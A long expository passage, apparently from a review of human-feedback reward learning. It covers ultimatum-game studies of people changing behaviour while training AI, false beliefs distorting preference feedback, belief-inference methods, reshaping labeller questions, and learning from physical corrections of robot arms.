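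TRIADS also describes a version, absent from the 2023 paper, in which participants learned that nobody in the study would meet the AI. The results were again very similar. This is some evidence against the idea that people reject offers in order to help others, because participants in that version had nobody to help.

### What the rejections do to an inferred preference

A simple model of fairness shows how much this could matter to a learner. The economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed in 1999 that people value their own money but dislike having less than someone else. For a responder who receives s dollars out of 10, with s no more than 5, the model gives

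value of accepting = s − a(10 − 2s)

The term 10 − 2s is how much more the proposer gets than the responder, and a is how strongly the responder dislikes being behind. Rejecting leaves both players with nothing, which is worth 0. The responder therefore accepts if s − a(10 − 2s) is at least 0, and the lowest offer she accepts determines a:

| Lowest offer accepted | Inferred value of a |
|---|---|
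| $1 | 0.13 |
| $2 | 0.33 |
| $3 | 0.75 |
| $4 | 2.00 |

Suppose that a responder normally accepts $2 or more but accepts only $3 or more when she is training an AI. These thresholds are illustrative, because Treiman and her co-authors measured how often people accepted each amount and did not estimate the value of a. A learner that sees only the training rounds would infer a = 0.75 instead of 0.33, meaning that she would pay 75 cents to reduce the proposer's lead by one dollar, when she would normally pay 33 cents.

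That error would affect later decisions. If an assistant used the estimate to decide on a $2.50 offer for her, it would value the deal at 2.50 − 0.75 × 5 = −$1.25 and reject it. Under the correct estimate, the deal is worth about $0.83 to her, so she would have accepted it. The table also shows that a one-dollar shift has a larger effect on the estimate at higher thresholds, since moving from $3 to $4 raises a from 0.75 to 2.

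A designer could try to represent the effect of training explicitly. Let T be the extra value that the responder places on rejecting an offer when an AI is learning from her. She now accepts only if

s − a(10 − 2s) ≥ T

Her threshold is $3 if a = 0.33 and T = $1.67, but also if a = 0.75 and T = $0, so the training rounds alone are not enough to determine a.

If people like her in the control group, where nobody mentions training, accept $2, then a is 0.33 and T accounts for the rest of the shift. This works for groups, but to do the same for an individual, the designer would need to observe that person in both situations and assume that the first did not affect the second.

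Larger sums might also help. With $100 to split, someone with a = 0.75 and T = 0 would accept no less than $30, while someone with a = 0.33 would accept as little as $21 if T stayed at $1.67. However, T might grow with the stakes. As Treiman and colleagues note, people also tend to accept more unfair offers when more money is involved, which this version of the model does not predict. The larger game would therefore need its own control group.

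### When the training stops

*The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) reports five experiments with the same game. People again changed their behaviour to train an AI to make fair proposals, whether or not they could benefit from the training themselves. The researchers then invited participants to play again and told them that no AI would learn from their responses this time. Those who had trained an AI kept behaving as they had during training. The researchers conclude that the new behaviour had become a habit.

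This complicates the most obvious check on an inferred preference, which is to see what the person chooses outside the interaction. Suppose a designer later tests the responder whose threshold rose from $2 to $3 during training. If she still rejects offers below $3 in a game that doesn't train an AI, the test appears to confirm the inflated estimate of a. To detect the change, the designer would need to have tested her before training or to compare her with people who never trained an AI.

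There are possible explanations other than habit. People may want to be consistent with their earlier choices, or may doubt the assurance that nobody is using their responses any more. Playing a dozen or so rounds while thinking about what an AI ought to offer might also have changed their view of what is fair. In that case, their later choices would reflect a real preference, but one that the training had helped to produce.

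Other evidence suggests that attitudes to unequal splits can change during an experiment. In *Advantageous and disadvantageous inequality aversion can be taught* (2025), participants responded to ultimatum offers before and after learning another person's preferences. The researchers concluded that this kind of learning can teach people to dislike inequality, whether they receive the smaller or the larger share.

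### Intuition or a deliberate lesson

In the experiments described so far, people trained an AI that would make offers, so rejecting a low offer could improve later ones. In *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* (2025), Treiman, Ho and Kool again had participants respond to offers, but this time to train an AI that would also be a responder. It would later decide whether to accept proposals made by the participants themselves or, in another version, by other participants.

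This reverses the financial incentive for someone who will be proposing to the AI. If she teaches the AI to accept $1 out of $10, she can later offer it $1 and keep $9, whereas she can keep only $7 if she teaches it to reject anything below $3. Accepting every offer therefore pays more both now and later, so someone who worked out how to earn the most would never reject one.

Participants rejected unfair offers anyway. The researchers take this as a sign that people who train an AI rely more on intuition, guided by social norms, than on deliberate calculation. The three experiments are strong evidence against the idea that the participants were investing, because rejecting an offer is a bad investment in this game.

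It is less clear that the participants were acting on intuition. Someone could decide after careful thought that an AI should refuse unfair offers, including her own. The design separates people who maximise their earnings from people who do not, which is not the same as separating slow from fast thinking. Asking participants for their reasons and limiting their time to answer would both help.

In *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*, a Washington University in St. Louis news release about the 2024 paper, Kool suggests that participants may not have thought about future consequences or felt much obligation to make AI more ethical. The experiment may simply have brought out a natural tendency to reject offers that seem unfair. According to the release, the researchers did not ask participants about their motives or strategies.

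A natural tendency cannot be the whole explanation, since the control group presumably had it too and rejected fewer offers, so something about the training condition must have strengthened it. One possible cause in the 2023 experiments is the webcam. The webcam picture reminded participants that an AI would learn from them, but it may also have made them feel watched, and people may be more willing to defend fairness when others are watching. A control group that saw the webcam and was told that the researchers were recording its choices for some other purpose would help separate the two effects.

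The motive affects how a learner should use the rejections. Whatever the motive, the designer can estimate the size of the shift from a control group and subtract it when predicting what the person would accept for herself. But the subtracted part contains information about how the person wants an AI to behave if the rejections are lessons, and very little if they are reactions to a webcam. Milli and Dragan's result about learners that wrongly assume a person is teaching is a reason for caution about treating the rejections as lessons, although their robots learned from demonstrations.

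### In what sense the choices are biased

Treiman and her co-authors do not always measure bias against the same standard. Their 2023 paper compares people who are training an AI with people who are not, and concludes that behaviour during training may not match "baseline preferences". By that standard, only the rejections beyond the baseline are a problem. Their 2025 paper says that people embed their biases into AI, and that this is a challenge for AI "designed to make optimal decisions". If optimal means earning the most money, then every rejection is a mistake, including rejections by people who know nothing about training.

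Even when they are not training an AI, responders reject some offers, which is hard to explain if people care only about money. A designer who corrected the training data so that it showed people accepting every offer would therefore remove both the effect of their knowing they are training an AI and the concern for fairness that the game is supposed to measure.

Even the more modest correction, back to what people accept when nobody mentions training, can defeat their purpose. Suppose an AI proposer tries to keep as much as it can, so it offers the lowest amount it expects the responder to accept. It will offer $2 if she accepts that during training, or $3 if she holds out for $3. A designer who replaced the inferred a = 0.75 with her usual 0.33 would have a better estimate of what she will tolerate. But the AI would go back to offering $2, and she would have gained nothing from the money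 she gave up during training.

Choices people make without knowing they are training the AI proposer may mislead it more than choices they make knowingly. They show the worst treatment people will accept from an AI, which is different from the treatment they want. The opposite is true for an assistant that accepts offers on a participant's behalf. If it learned from the choices she made while knowingly training the proposer, it would reject the $2.50 that she would be glad to have. The assistant's estimate of her own preference would be biased, but "biased" is a poor description of what she was trying to teach the proposer.

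Not every rejection should be treated as a considered view about AI, though, because the researchers did not tell participants how the AI would use their choices. As Treiman and colleagues point out, it could have learned to maximise its own reward, to minimise the participant's, or to make fair offers. Rejecting $3 is a sensible response to an AI that keeps as much as people will let it. But an AI that copied how people respond would learn from the same rejection to turn down $3 itself. Participants who imagined different learning methods may have made the same choice while wanting different things.

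People also disagree about what is fair. An equal split is an obvious standard when two strangers divide $10, but Treiman and colleagues contrast this with the allocation of donated kidneys, where people disagree about how much weight to give waiting time, age and urgency. If everyone adjusts their choices to promote their own standard, the data will reflect several incompatible standards. Treiman and colleagues also warn that a doctor might train a system to confirm her diagnoses, which would make it less likely to point out evidence against them.

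Not everyone who trains an AI wants to improve it. In 2016, Microsoft released a chatbot called Tay that learned from its conversations on Twitter. Users deliberately taught it to post racist and antisemitic messages, and the company shut it down within 16 hours. Those messages accurately reflected what the users wanted Tay to do, but that was not a reason for Microsoft to go along with them.

Treiman and her co-authors recommend that developers account for how an AI system changes the behaviour it learns from, but they do not offer an algorithm for this. They expect people who know how an AI learns to adapt to that as well. For example, people might punish low offers more if they knew the AI's objective was to maximise its own earnings. Explaining the learning method would make people's choices easier to interpret, but it could also change those choices again.

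### Human and AI partners

Participants in the 2023 experiments received offers from both humans and AI, whether or not they were training an AI. This let the researchers separate the effect of knowing that one is training an AI from the effect of knowing that one is playing against one. They found no significant difference in how people responded to offers from humans and from AI. In the first experiment, the difference was borderline significant in one analysis (p = 0.051) but not in the other (p = 0.18), and in the second experiment it was far from significant.

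This was unexpected because most of the earlier experiments that Treiman and colleagues review found that people accept unfair offers more readily from a computer than from a person, although one study from 2013 found the opposite. They suggest that their own participants may not have felt much about either partner, since both appeared only as anonymous icons on a screen. In one of the earlier studies, by contrast, the proposer was an actor sitting across from the participant.

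A much larger experiment also found only a small difference among responders. Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues (2025), in *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, had 2,905 people play five economic games, while 647 others tried to tell AI decisions from human ones. In some rounds, an early version of ChatGPT made the decision for a player, who still received the money. As responders in the ultimatum game, people demanded at least 4.17 units out of 10 on average when ChatGPT made the offer and 4.12 when a human did. The difference is statistically significant (p = 0.027), but it is only one twentieth of a unit. (Both averages are well above the illustrative thresholds of $2 and $3.)

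The same people treated ChatGPT noticeably worse in other roles:

| Decision | Partner's choice made by ChatGPT | Partner's choice made by a human |
|---|---|---|
| Average offer in the ultimatum game, out of 10 | 4.53 | 4.81 |
| Share who trusted the partner with money | 62% | 74% |
| Share who cooperated in a prisoner's dilemma | 49% | 56% |

In all of these cases, the participants' choices affected a real person. Those who were less generous to ChatGPT left the player it represented with less money.

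Who receives the AI's share seems to matter to responders too. In *Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI?*, Fu, Hanaki and Wang (2026) had people bargain over 100 points with another participant or with an AI agent based on a GPT model. A player who rejected an offer could make a counteroffer, but the delay reduced what both players would earn. Responders were about as willing to accept unfair offers from a human as from an AI whose earnings went to nobody. When the AI's earnings might go to another participant, responders accepted more of its unfair offers.

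The Fehr–Schmidt model predicts the opposite of this result. It predicts that a responder will accept almost any offer when the AI's points go to nobody, because no other person ends up with more than she does. If a person receives the points, she should reject more offers because she dislikes having less than someone else. Participants instead rejected fewer, perhaps because a rejection would now take money away from someone. A single number for how much a person dislikes being behind cannot capture that concern, and a learner that fitted that number to each situation would infer different preferences for the same person.

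Fu and colleagues also review several experiments with apparently conflicting results. Ozkes and colleagues found in 2024 that people treated human and algorithmic opponents similarly overall, but gave up higher payoffs more readily when the algorithm's earnings went to a human. Borthakur and colleagues found in 2025 that people who played repeatedly were more likely to reject an offer that left them behind if it came from an AI, and less likely to reject one that put them ahead. Erlei and colleagues found in 2022 that many responders preferred a human opponent to an autonomous AI even when this cost them money.

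In other games, people often seem to be more selfish towards machines. *The art of compensation* (2024) cites a review of more than 90 experiments with computerised players, which found that people became more selfish and tried to exploit them. However, the machine's behaviour matters. In *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly* (2026), 1,152 people played social dilemma games with AI agents that behaved selfishly, cooperatively or fairly. Only the fair agents received about as much cooperation as human partners did, even though they sometimes broke promises. Responses may also depend on where people live, according to *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* (2025), which compares players in Japan and the United States.

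The partners in these experiments were not learning from the participants, so the results do not show how strongly people would try to teach each kind of partner. They do suggest that a preference inferred from how people treat an AI may not carry over to how they treat other people, or an AI that works for someone else. What people believe about their partner can matter as much as what the partner actually is. When Dvorak and colleagues left participants unsure whether ChatGPT or a human was making the other player's decisions, the participants expected others to hand decisions to ChatGPT often, but still played as if they were facing a human.

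## Experiments on false beliefs about the environment or the agent

A person who judges a robot's route often has to guess what would happen along it, whereas someone who rejects an offer in the ultimatum game knows exactly what her rejection will do. If the person judging the route wrongly thinks a ledge is icy, she will steer the robot away from it, and a learner whose model correctly treats the ledge as dry may infer that she dislikes ledges.

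Gong (2022), in *What Do You Want Me To Do?*, gives the example of a waterproof robot that delivers packages on a campus. A user who thinks rain will damage the robot prefers covered routes on wet days. If the learner concludes that she values covered routes for their own sake, the robot will take detours to stay under cover even in sunshine, when her concern about rain doesn't apply.

### Planning a path past a cliff

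Shaheen, West and Zhang (2026), in *Empirical Evidence and Analysis of a Critical Pitfall in Reward Learning*, tested whether beliefs of this kind change people's feedback. They asked 211 people, nearly all from Arizona State University, to help plan routes for Elfie, a cartoon elf, across a grid full of holes. Everyone had the same goal of getting Elfie to a cookie while avoiding the holes. The researchers varied only what people believed about the ground.

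The first stage gave participants a starting belief. They all saw pictures of both dry grass and ice, and the researchers then randomly assigned each person to one surface. Participants rated how likely Elfie was to slip on a route beside the holes and on a route away from them, and drew their own route.

In the second stage, each participant received one of two messages at random. One described the ground as stable and the cliff edges as completely safe, while the other described slippery tiles that sloped towards the cliffs. Participants rated the risk again and then played three games in random order. In one they chose between two routes, and in another they corrected a planned route by dragging points on it. In the third they blocked a route with up to five obstacles, and the program kept the part of the route before each obstacle and replanned the rest.

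The researchers scored each person's feedback by how close the resulting routes came to the best route for slippery ground and how far they stayed from the best route for stable ground. They computed the best routes using a penalty of 1 for each step and 100 for falling into a hole. On slippery ground, Elfie had a one in three chance of slipping from any tile beside a hole. Stepping on such a tile therefore carried an average penalty of about 33 points, which justified a long detour that would only add steps on stable ground.

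A *mediation analysis* estimates how much of the message's effect on feedback passed through people's beliefs. It multiplies the message's effect on perceived risk (a) by the difference in feedback that goes with a difference in perceived risk among people who received the same message (b). The product is the indirect effect, and the rest of the message's effect on feedback is the direct effect. All figures in the table are in standard deviations, and larger numbers mean more caution after the danger message than after the safe one.

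| Picture of the ground | Message on perceived risk (a) | Perceived risk on feedback (b) | Indirect effect (95% interval) | Direct effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grass | 1.33 | 0.45 | 0.59 (0.29 to 0.92) | 0.48 |
| Ice | 0.92 | 0.36 | 0.33 (0.15 to 0.55) | 0.66 |

The message's direct and indirect effects together shifted feedback by about one standard deviation with either picture. Perceived risk accounts for a little over half of that shift on grass and a third on ice, though the difference between the indirect effects could be due to chance.

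Shaheen and colleagues don't give separate effect sizes for the three games, but they report that neither effect differed significantly between games (p ≥ 0.43 on grass and p ≥ 0.12 on ice). These results give a designer no reason to expect that switching from comparisons to corrections would get rid of the problem, though they don't prove that the effects were equal.

The estimate of the message's overall effect is reliable because the researchers assigned the message at random. The split into direct and indirect effects is less certain because they did not randomize perceived risk. An anxious person might rate the edge as dangerous and also keep Elfie away from it whatever the ground was like. Controlling for the ratings and routes from the first stage accounts for some of these differences between people.

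The large direct effect is also hard to interpret. A single five-point question may measure beliefs too crudely, or people may have responded to the tone of the messages. The researchers tried to avoid this by describing the ground instead of telling people what to do, but one message began with "Relax" and the other with "BE CAREFUL!"

Participants never saw Elfie carry out a plan, so we can only infer that the result also holds when people react to an agent as it moves. Watching a robot cross the ledge safely could correct a false belief, but as Shaheen and colleagues point out, a cautious person may never let the robot try. Even without new evidence, feedback from participants who saw ice became slightly less cautious between the first game and the third (by 0.17 standard deviations, p = 0.009).

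Simulations by Hong and colleagues suggest that a false belief harms reward inference only to the extent that it changes what people do. If no sensible route goes near the ledge, it doesn't matter whether the user thinks the ledge is icy.

### Three models of what people compare

Elfie's planners judged whole routes, but in RLHF people often compare short clips of behaviour that end before the task does. How good a clip looks then depends on what the person thinks will happen next. Researchers have proposed several models of this judgement. They all use the Boltzmann rule, but each puts a different score in the place of the reward:

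| Model | Score of a clip, summed over its steps | What the person judges |
|---|---|---|
| Partial return | r(s, a) | The rewards inside the clip |
| Regret | A\*(s, a) = Q\*(s, a) − V\*(s) | How far each action falls short of the best possible policy |
| Belief-based | Aᵇ(s, a) = Qᵇ(s, a) − Vᵇ(s) | How each action compares with the policy b that the person expects of the agent |

Q and V are defined as in COACH, except that the agent afterwards follows the best possible policy (\*) or the policy the person has in mind (b) instead of its current policy. A\* is never positive, and regret is −A\*.

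RLHF usually assumes that people's preferences depend on partial return. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*, illustrate the weakness of this assumption with an agent that loses a point for every step until it reaches a goal. In one clip it takes two steps towards the goal, and in another it takes two steps away. Both clips have a partial return of −2, so the partial-return model predicts that people will choose between them at random. The second clip has a regret of 4, because the agent wasted two steps and needs two more to get back. At β = 1, the regret model therefore predicts that 98% of people will prefer the first clip. In a 2022 study, Knox and several of the same colleagues found that regret also fitted real people's comparisons better than partial return did.

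But the regret model assumes that people expect flawless behaviour after the clip ends. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, propose the belief-based model because people may have doubts about the agent. They illustrate it with a choice between a safe and a risky action. Suppose the safe action leads to a certain reward of 0, while the risky one leads to a second decision, worth 1 if the agent gets it right and −1 if it gets it wrong. If the agent errs with probability p, the risky action is worth

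(1 − p) − p = 1 − 2p

which is positive only if p is below one half.

Suppose people compare two clips that both end before the second decision. Neither clip contains any reward, so the partial return model predicts an even split. The regret model assumes that the agent will decide correctly. The risky action is then worth 1, and the model predicts that 73% of people will prefer it. If people instead expect the agent to err 80% of the time, the risky action is worth −0.6 to them, and the belief-based model predicts that 35% will prefer it.

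A learner that assumes the regret model would wrongly conclude from that 35% that even the best outcome of the risky action is worse than playing safe. In fact, these people value winning at 1 but doubt that the agent will win.

### What a labeller should believe

Dandekar and colleagues also ask what people who label clips should believe about the agent. They judge a belief by how well the trained agent performs, rather than by how accurately a learner recovers the labeller's reward function. The ideal belief leads to the best agent that can be trained on the available clips. If that agent will still make many mistakes, it performs better when the labeller prefers the safe action. If the agent could learn any policy and had unlimited noise-free comparisons, the labeller should assume that it will behave perfectly.

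They prove a limit on how much a false belief can cost. Let δ be the difference between the ideal belief and the labeller's actual belief about the value of one action in one state. Then

return with the actual belief ≥ return with the ideal belief − δ / (1 − γ)

where γ is the discount factor, the weight of a reward one step later relative to a reward now. The false belief can cost the agent at most δ on each visit to that state, and the discounted number of visits can't exceed 1 / (1 − γ). If δ is 2, the loss is at most 20 when γ is 0.9 and at most 200 when γ is 0.99.

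The theorem assumes single-step clips, noiseless comparisons, and a policy with a separate entry for every state. It also assumes that training produces a deterministic policy that is consistent with every comparison. The proof treats the ideal belief as an accurate estimate of what the best agent would achieve, but the definition requires only that the belief lead to that agent.

Dandekar and colleagues extend the bound to several false beliefs by using the largest δ. This is too optimistic when a labeller makes two errors about the same decision. Suppose two actions are worth 10 and 9, and she underrates the first and overrates the second by 0.6 each. She will prefer the second, so the agent loses 1 on every visit, although neither error is larger than 0.6.

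To test a less restricted case, they simulated an agent on a 7 by 7 grid with a goal worth 200 and two cliff squares that each cost 200. The agent moved at random some of the time, however well it was trained. Simulated labellers compared clips on the assumption that the agent would behave as well as possible given some amount of random movement, which could be more or less than the true amount. The table shows the average return after training:

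| Random moves the labeller assumed | Agent: 0% random | Agent: 10% random | Agent: 30% random | Agent: 50% random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 7.92 | 3.11 | −4.07 | −8.45 |
| 10% | 3.49 | 1.47 | −4.92 | −10.91 |
| 30% | 1.71 | −0.88 | −3.70 | −8.18 |
| 50% | 3.47 | −0.32 | −4.14 | −7.36 |

For three of the four agents, the result was best when the labeller correctly assumed how often the agent moved at random. Labellers who assumed a perfect agent taught unreliable agents to walk beside the cliff, and those agents often fell off. But when the agent moved at random 10% of the time, the labeller who assumed it never did so got a better result than the one who assumed the correct rate. For the least reliable agent, assuming 10% random moves gave a worse result than assuming none, even though 10% was closer to the true rate.

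### A car that crashed in a video

Dandekar and colleagues then tested whether people's comparisons depend on their beliefs about a self-driving car. One group watched a video in which a simulated car obeyed the traffic laws and overtook a slower car. A second group saw the car drift across lanes and crash, and a third group saw no video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips. Both cars in each pair drove legally, but one drove faster, which would be dangerous if it made a mistake.

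People who had seen the crash preferred cautious driving more than people who had seen the good driving did (p = 0.015). The effect size, Cliff's delta, was 0.31, which means that if we picked a person at random from each group, the person who had seen the crash would prefer more cautious driving 31 percentage points more often than the reverse. The group that saw no video did not differ significantly from either of the others.

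These results depend on heavy filtering. The researchers recruited 259 people, but only 146 passed the quality checks, and the analysis used 46 from each group. It also included only answers that people gave with extreme confidence.

Participants' written comments, which the language model GPT-4 scored, showed less confidence in the car's driving after the crash. But the crash may also have reminded participants how bad accidents are, so that they would give safety more weight even with a car they trusted. A learner would need to treat these two effects differently, because only the greater concern for safety is relevant to how a different car should drive.

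### Advantage mistaken for reward

Suppose people do judge clips by regret, but the learner assumes they judge by partial return. The rewards it infers from the comparisons are then actually the optimal advantages A\*. Knox and colleagues show that this is harmless if the learner gets A\* exactly right. The best action in any state has an advantage of 0 and every worse action has a negative one, so an agent that maximises the sum of advantages can get at most 0, and only by always taking a best action.

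In practice the estimates contain errors, and one kind can't be detected from the comparisons. If the learner adds the same constant to the score of every step, the difference in score between two clips of equal length stays the same. But the constant matters a lot to an agent that can decide when to end the task.

For the agent that loses a point per step on the way to a goal, pacing one step back and one step forward has a total advantage of −2 because it wastes two steps. If the learner adds 1.5 to every step, each round of pacing earns 1 point, and the agent paces forever, like the dog that never enters the house. With a negative constant, a robot that should patrol a building indefinitely would lose a little on every step, so it would eventually do better by quitting, even at a heavy one-off penalty.

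Knox and colleagues recommend including clips that continue after the task ends, with a reward of 0 for each extra step. This gives the learner a fixed point for its scores. In 30 randomly generated grid tasks, adding these clips moved the best score in each state closer to 0, but not all the way.

Their argument may also explain why RLHF works well for chat assistants. Developers usually train an assistant to give the highest-scoring reply at each turn without considering later turns. This would be arbitrary if the scores were rewards, because an ordinary agent should also count later rewards. But it is correct if the scores are optimal advantages, which already account for later rewards.

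This no longer works if people judge actions against the policy of a flawed agent. Suppose they expect the agent in the earlier example to play safe, and to err 80% of the time if it took the risk. Relative to that policy, the safe action has an advantage of 0 and the risky one −0.6. At the second decision, the right choice has an advantage of 1.6 and the wrong one −0.4. An agent that picks the action with the highest advantage at each step plays safe and gets nothing. An agent that adds the advantages values taking the risk and then choosing correctly at −0.6 + 1.6 = 1, which is its true value. Adding therefore works better here if the agent is more capable than people think, but it brings back the problem of the unknown constant.

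### Inferring beliefs together with preferences

One way to correct for false beliefs is to infer them along with the reward. Gong and Zhang (2020), in *What Is It You Really Want of Me?*, do this with ratings of a robot's behaviour. They assume that a person works out what the robot should do, given her preferences and her beliefs about the effects of its actions, and rates the robot by how well it matches that expectation:

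expected rating = highest rating × (π(a₁|s₁) × … × π(aₙ|sₙ))^(1/n)

Here π(a|s) is the probability that the robot takes action a in state s under the policy she expects. If the highest rating is 10 and the robot takes three actions that each had a 90% probability, the expected rating is 9. If one of the three instead had a 10% probability, the expected rating falls to 4.3.

The algorithm starts with a prior over reward functions and beliefs. It repeatedly draws pairs of the two, calculates the policy the person would expect under each pair, and gives more weight to pairs that predict her ratings well.

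Gong reports a simulation on a grid of 49 squares in which a person wrongly believed that the robot's "up" and "down" commands were swapped. When the algorithm assumed that her beliefs were correct, the distance between the inferred reward and the true one was 26.7. Inferring her beliefs as well reduced the distance by roughly half, to 12.2. When she had all four directions wrong, inferring her beliefs also roughly halved the distance, from 24.0 to 12.6.

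In a study with real people, a robot fetched coffee and could use an umbrella in the rain, at the risk of spilling the coffee. One group saw a humanoid robot and the other a plainer mobile robot. The researchers had made the humanoid less likely to spill, but people rated its risk of spilling higher, at 3.58 on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 2.92 for the mobile robot (p = 0.047). They also cared more about the humanoid getting wet (3.67 against 2.83, p = 0.027).

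From the ratings alone, the algorithm that inferred people's beliefs found, correctly, that they cared more about keeping the humanoid dry, while the version that assumed their beliefs were correct found the opposite. The standard assumption therefore gave the wrong answer, but each group had only 12 valid participants, and the experiment tested only whether the algorithm could tell which of two averages was higher. It does not show that the method can accurately measure an individual's beliefs or preferences.

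More fundamentally, different combinations of beliefs and preferences can produce the same feedback. Someone who keeps Elfie away from the holes may believe that there is a one in three chance of a fall that loses 100 points. Or she may know that the ground is safe but dislike each step beside a hole as much as losing about 33 points. Both explanations would fit her corrections about equally well, so neither her belief nor her preference can be identified from them.

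Gong acknowledges that inferring beliefs makes this problem worse, and relies on the prior to choose between explanations. Relying on the prior is reasonable when the designer has good evidence about what people tend to believe, but otherwise the assumed prior determines the result. Gong later adapted the approach to comparisons of clips and tested it on simulated people in tasks such as Lunar Lander. He concludes that it can improve the agent's performance even when it doesn't recover the reward function perfectly.

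More evidence about a person's beliefs would help more than a better algorithm. In *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018) first learn what a person believes about the effects of actions from tasks where the goal is known, then use those beliefs to infer her goals in other tasks. In simulation, this recovered accurate rewards from the demonstrations of a user with false beliefs, while the standard method failed. Their method works only if the person's beliefs stay the same across tasks.

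A designer could also ask people what they believe, as Shaheen and colleagues did. But in their trial, the answers accounted for at most a little over half of the message's effect on feedback. A learner that corrected only for stated beliefs might leave much of the bias.

### Teaching people to fit the model

The opposite approach keeps the model of the human and changes how people give feedback. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) taught people how many points a vehicle could win or lose on a grid, then asked them to compare clips of its routes. They tried three ways of getting those comparisons to fit a chosen preference model more closely.

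The first intervention showed each clip's partial return or regret next to it. This can't work outside an experiment, because calculating these scores requires the reward function that the software is supposed to learn. The second taught people to calculate one of the scores. The third changed only the question. Instead of "Which path do you prefer?", people saw "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" to encourage partial return, or "Which path reflects better decision-making?" to encourage regret.

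The researchers measured whether the target model predicted people's comparisons better than it predicted a control group's. They also checked whether a reward function learned from those comparisons led to near-optimal behaviour more often.

| Intervention | Target model | People (intervention / control) | Comparisons closer to target | Better learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Showing the score | Partial return | 39 / 42 | Yes (p < 0.01) | Yes |
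| Showing the score | Regret | 43 / 42 | Yes (p < 0.01) | Yes |
| Training | Partial return | 10 / 10 | Yes (p < 0.01) | No, worse |
| Training | Regret | 10 / 10 | Yes (p < 0.01) | Yes |
| Training, then a different task | Partial return | 10 / 10 | Yes (p < 0.01) | Yes |
| Training, then a different task | Regret | 10 / 10 | No | Yes |
| New question | Partial return | 9 / 9 | Yes (p < 0.05) | Yes |
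| New question | Regret | 9 / 9 | Not significantly | Yes |

The effect of the question's wording is the most practical result, because a few words are easy to change, but the effect was small and hard to control. In a follow-up where tunnels sent the vehicle to random places, the researchers asked "Which path do you prefer to start with?" to make people count good and bad luck. The question instead moved people's comparisons significantly towards the regret model, which ignores luck.

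Training had a clearer effect, but people who had learned to calculate regret did not carry it over to a new task. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that the participants were tired, and note that the control group already judged by something close to regret. Oddly, the learned reward still improved. With ten people in each group, this may be due to chance differences between the groups. The p-values also come from tests on individual comparisons, which are not independent because each person made about 50 of them.

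One objection to this approach is that it changes the person to suit the model. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues reply that it changes only how the person expresses their reward function, not the function itself. This was almost certainly true in their experiments, because the reward was a points system they had just taught participants. Nobody has shown that it holds when people judge by their own values. In experiments by Treiman and colleagues, people who had changed their choices to train an AI kept making the new choices after the training ended.

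Even if her values stay the same, the new question may prevent her from expressing them. Someone who cares mainly about where a path leads can't say so when the question is about immediate outcomes. Her answers will fit the partial return model better, but that won't mean the learner understands her better. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest asking several questions and combining the answers, since each can reveal something different. For example, judging by outcomes shows that winning a lottery is better than losing it, while judging by decisions shows that buying the ticket was a mistake.

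Training people to fit a model also doesn't correct false beliefs. Someone who can calculate regret perfectly but thinks the ground is icy will calculate it for icy ground. To address this, Dandekar and colleagues recommend telling labellers about the agent's known limitations and showing them its latest behaviour between rounds of labelling. This also changes people, but by giving them information most of them would want. The cliff-path trial suggests that a short message can have a large effect.

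The message has that effect whether or not it is true, so the designer must be right. Gong and Zhang's method has the same weakness, because it assumes the robot's true abilities are known and treats any different view as the person's error. The user who keeps the delivery robot out of the rain may have noticed that its seal has cracked. A learner that attributes her caution to a false belief will send the robot into the rain anyway.

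## Physical corrections and interruptions of robots

The people who rerouted Elfie could take their time and drag exactly the points they wanted to move, but someone standing next to a real robot has to act while it moves. If the robot's arm is carrying her coffee too high above the table, she pushes it down, and the push may also tilt the cup or swing the arm towards her. A learner then has to infer which of these changes she wanted.

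### From a push to a preference

The usual way to make a robot arm safe to touch is *impedance control*. The arm gives way like a spring when someone pushes it and returns to its planned path when they let go, so a person who wants to correct the path has to keep holding the arm until the task ends. *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction* (Bajcsy, O'Malley and colleagues, 2017) instead treats the push as evidence that the robot has the wrong reward function.

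They assume that the reward for a path is a weighted sum of *features*, which are measurable properties of the path such as its length or its closeness to the table. The designer chooses the features, and the robot has to learn the person's weights. It handles each push in three steps:

1. The program estimates the path the person wanted by bending the planned path to fit the push, as in the reward-rational model. The start and end stay in place.
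2. It compares the bent path with the planned one. If a feature has increased, the program raises its weight, and if a feature has decreased, the program lowers its weight.
3. It plans the best path under the new weights, and the arm follows that path for the rest of the task.

In symbols, with θ for the weights, Φ for a path's feature totals and α for the learning rate:

new θ = old θ + α × (Φ(bent path) − Φ(planned path))

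This rule approximates the Boltzmann model, in which people choose pushes that improve the path but prefer not to push hard. The program looks for weights that make the observed pushes likely while staying close to its initial guess. The effort term drops out because the effort of a given push doesn't depend on the weights. If nobody pushes, the bent path is the same as the planned one, so the weights don't change and the robot learns nothing.

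Ten people from the University of California, Berkeley, all with technical backgrounds, physically corrected a robot arm as it carried a cup. Depending on the task, the arm tilted the cup, carried it too high or passed over a laptop. Each person tried the arm with the method that learned from pushes and with impedance control only. When the arm learned, they used less force (F = 86.29) and spent less time pushing (F = 75.52), and the arm did the task better (F = 21.85; p < 0.0001 for all three). They rated the learning arm's understanding of what they wanted at 5.1 out of 7, compared with 1.7 for the other version. But they did not find the learning arm more predictable, and one participant said that a hard enough push sometimes made it "seem to fall into another mode".

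The experiment gave the robot little chance to misinterpret participants. Each task had only one wrong weight, and the program adjusted only that weight. The researchers had also chosen the goal and shown participants the path to aim for.

### A push that changes two things

Suppose the robot is learning two weights, one for how close the cup is to the table and one for how close it is to the person. She wants her coffee carried low and doesn't care how near it comes to her, so the true weights are 0.5 and 0. The robot starts with both weights at 0 and uses a learning rate of 0.5. Whenever she pushes the arm down, it also swings towards her, which changes the second feature half as much as the first.

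| Push | Change in closeness to table | Change in closeness to person | Learned table weight | Learned person weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.175 |
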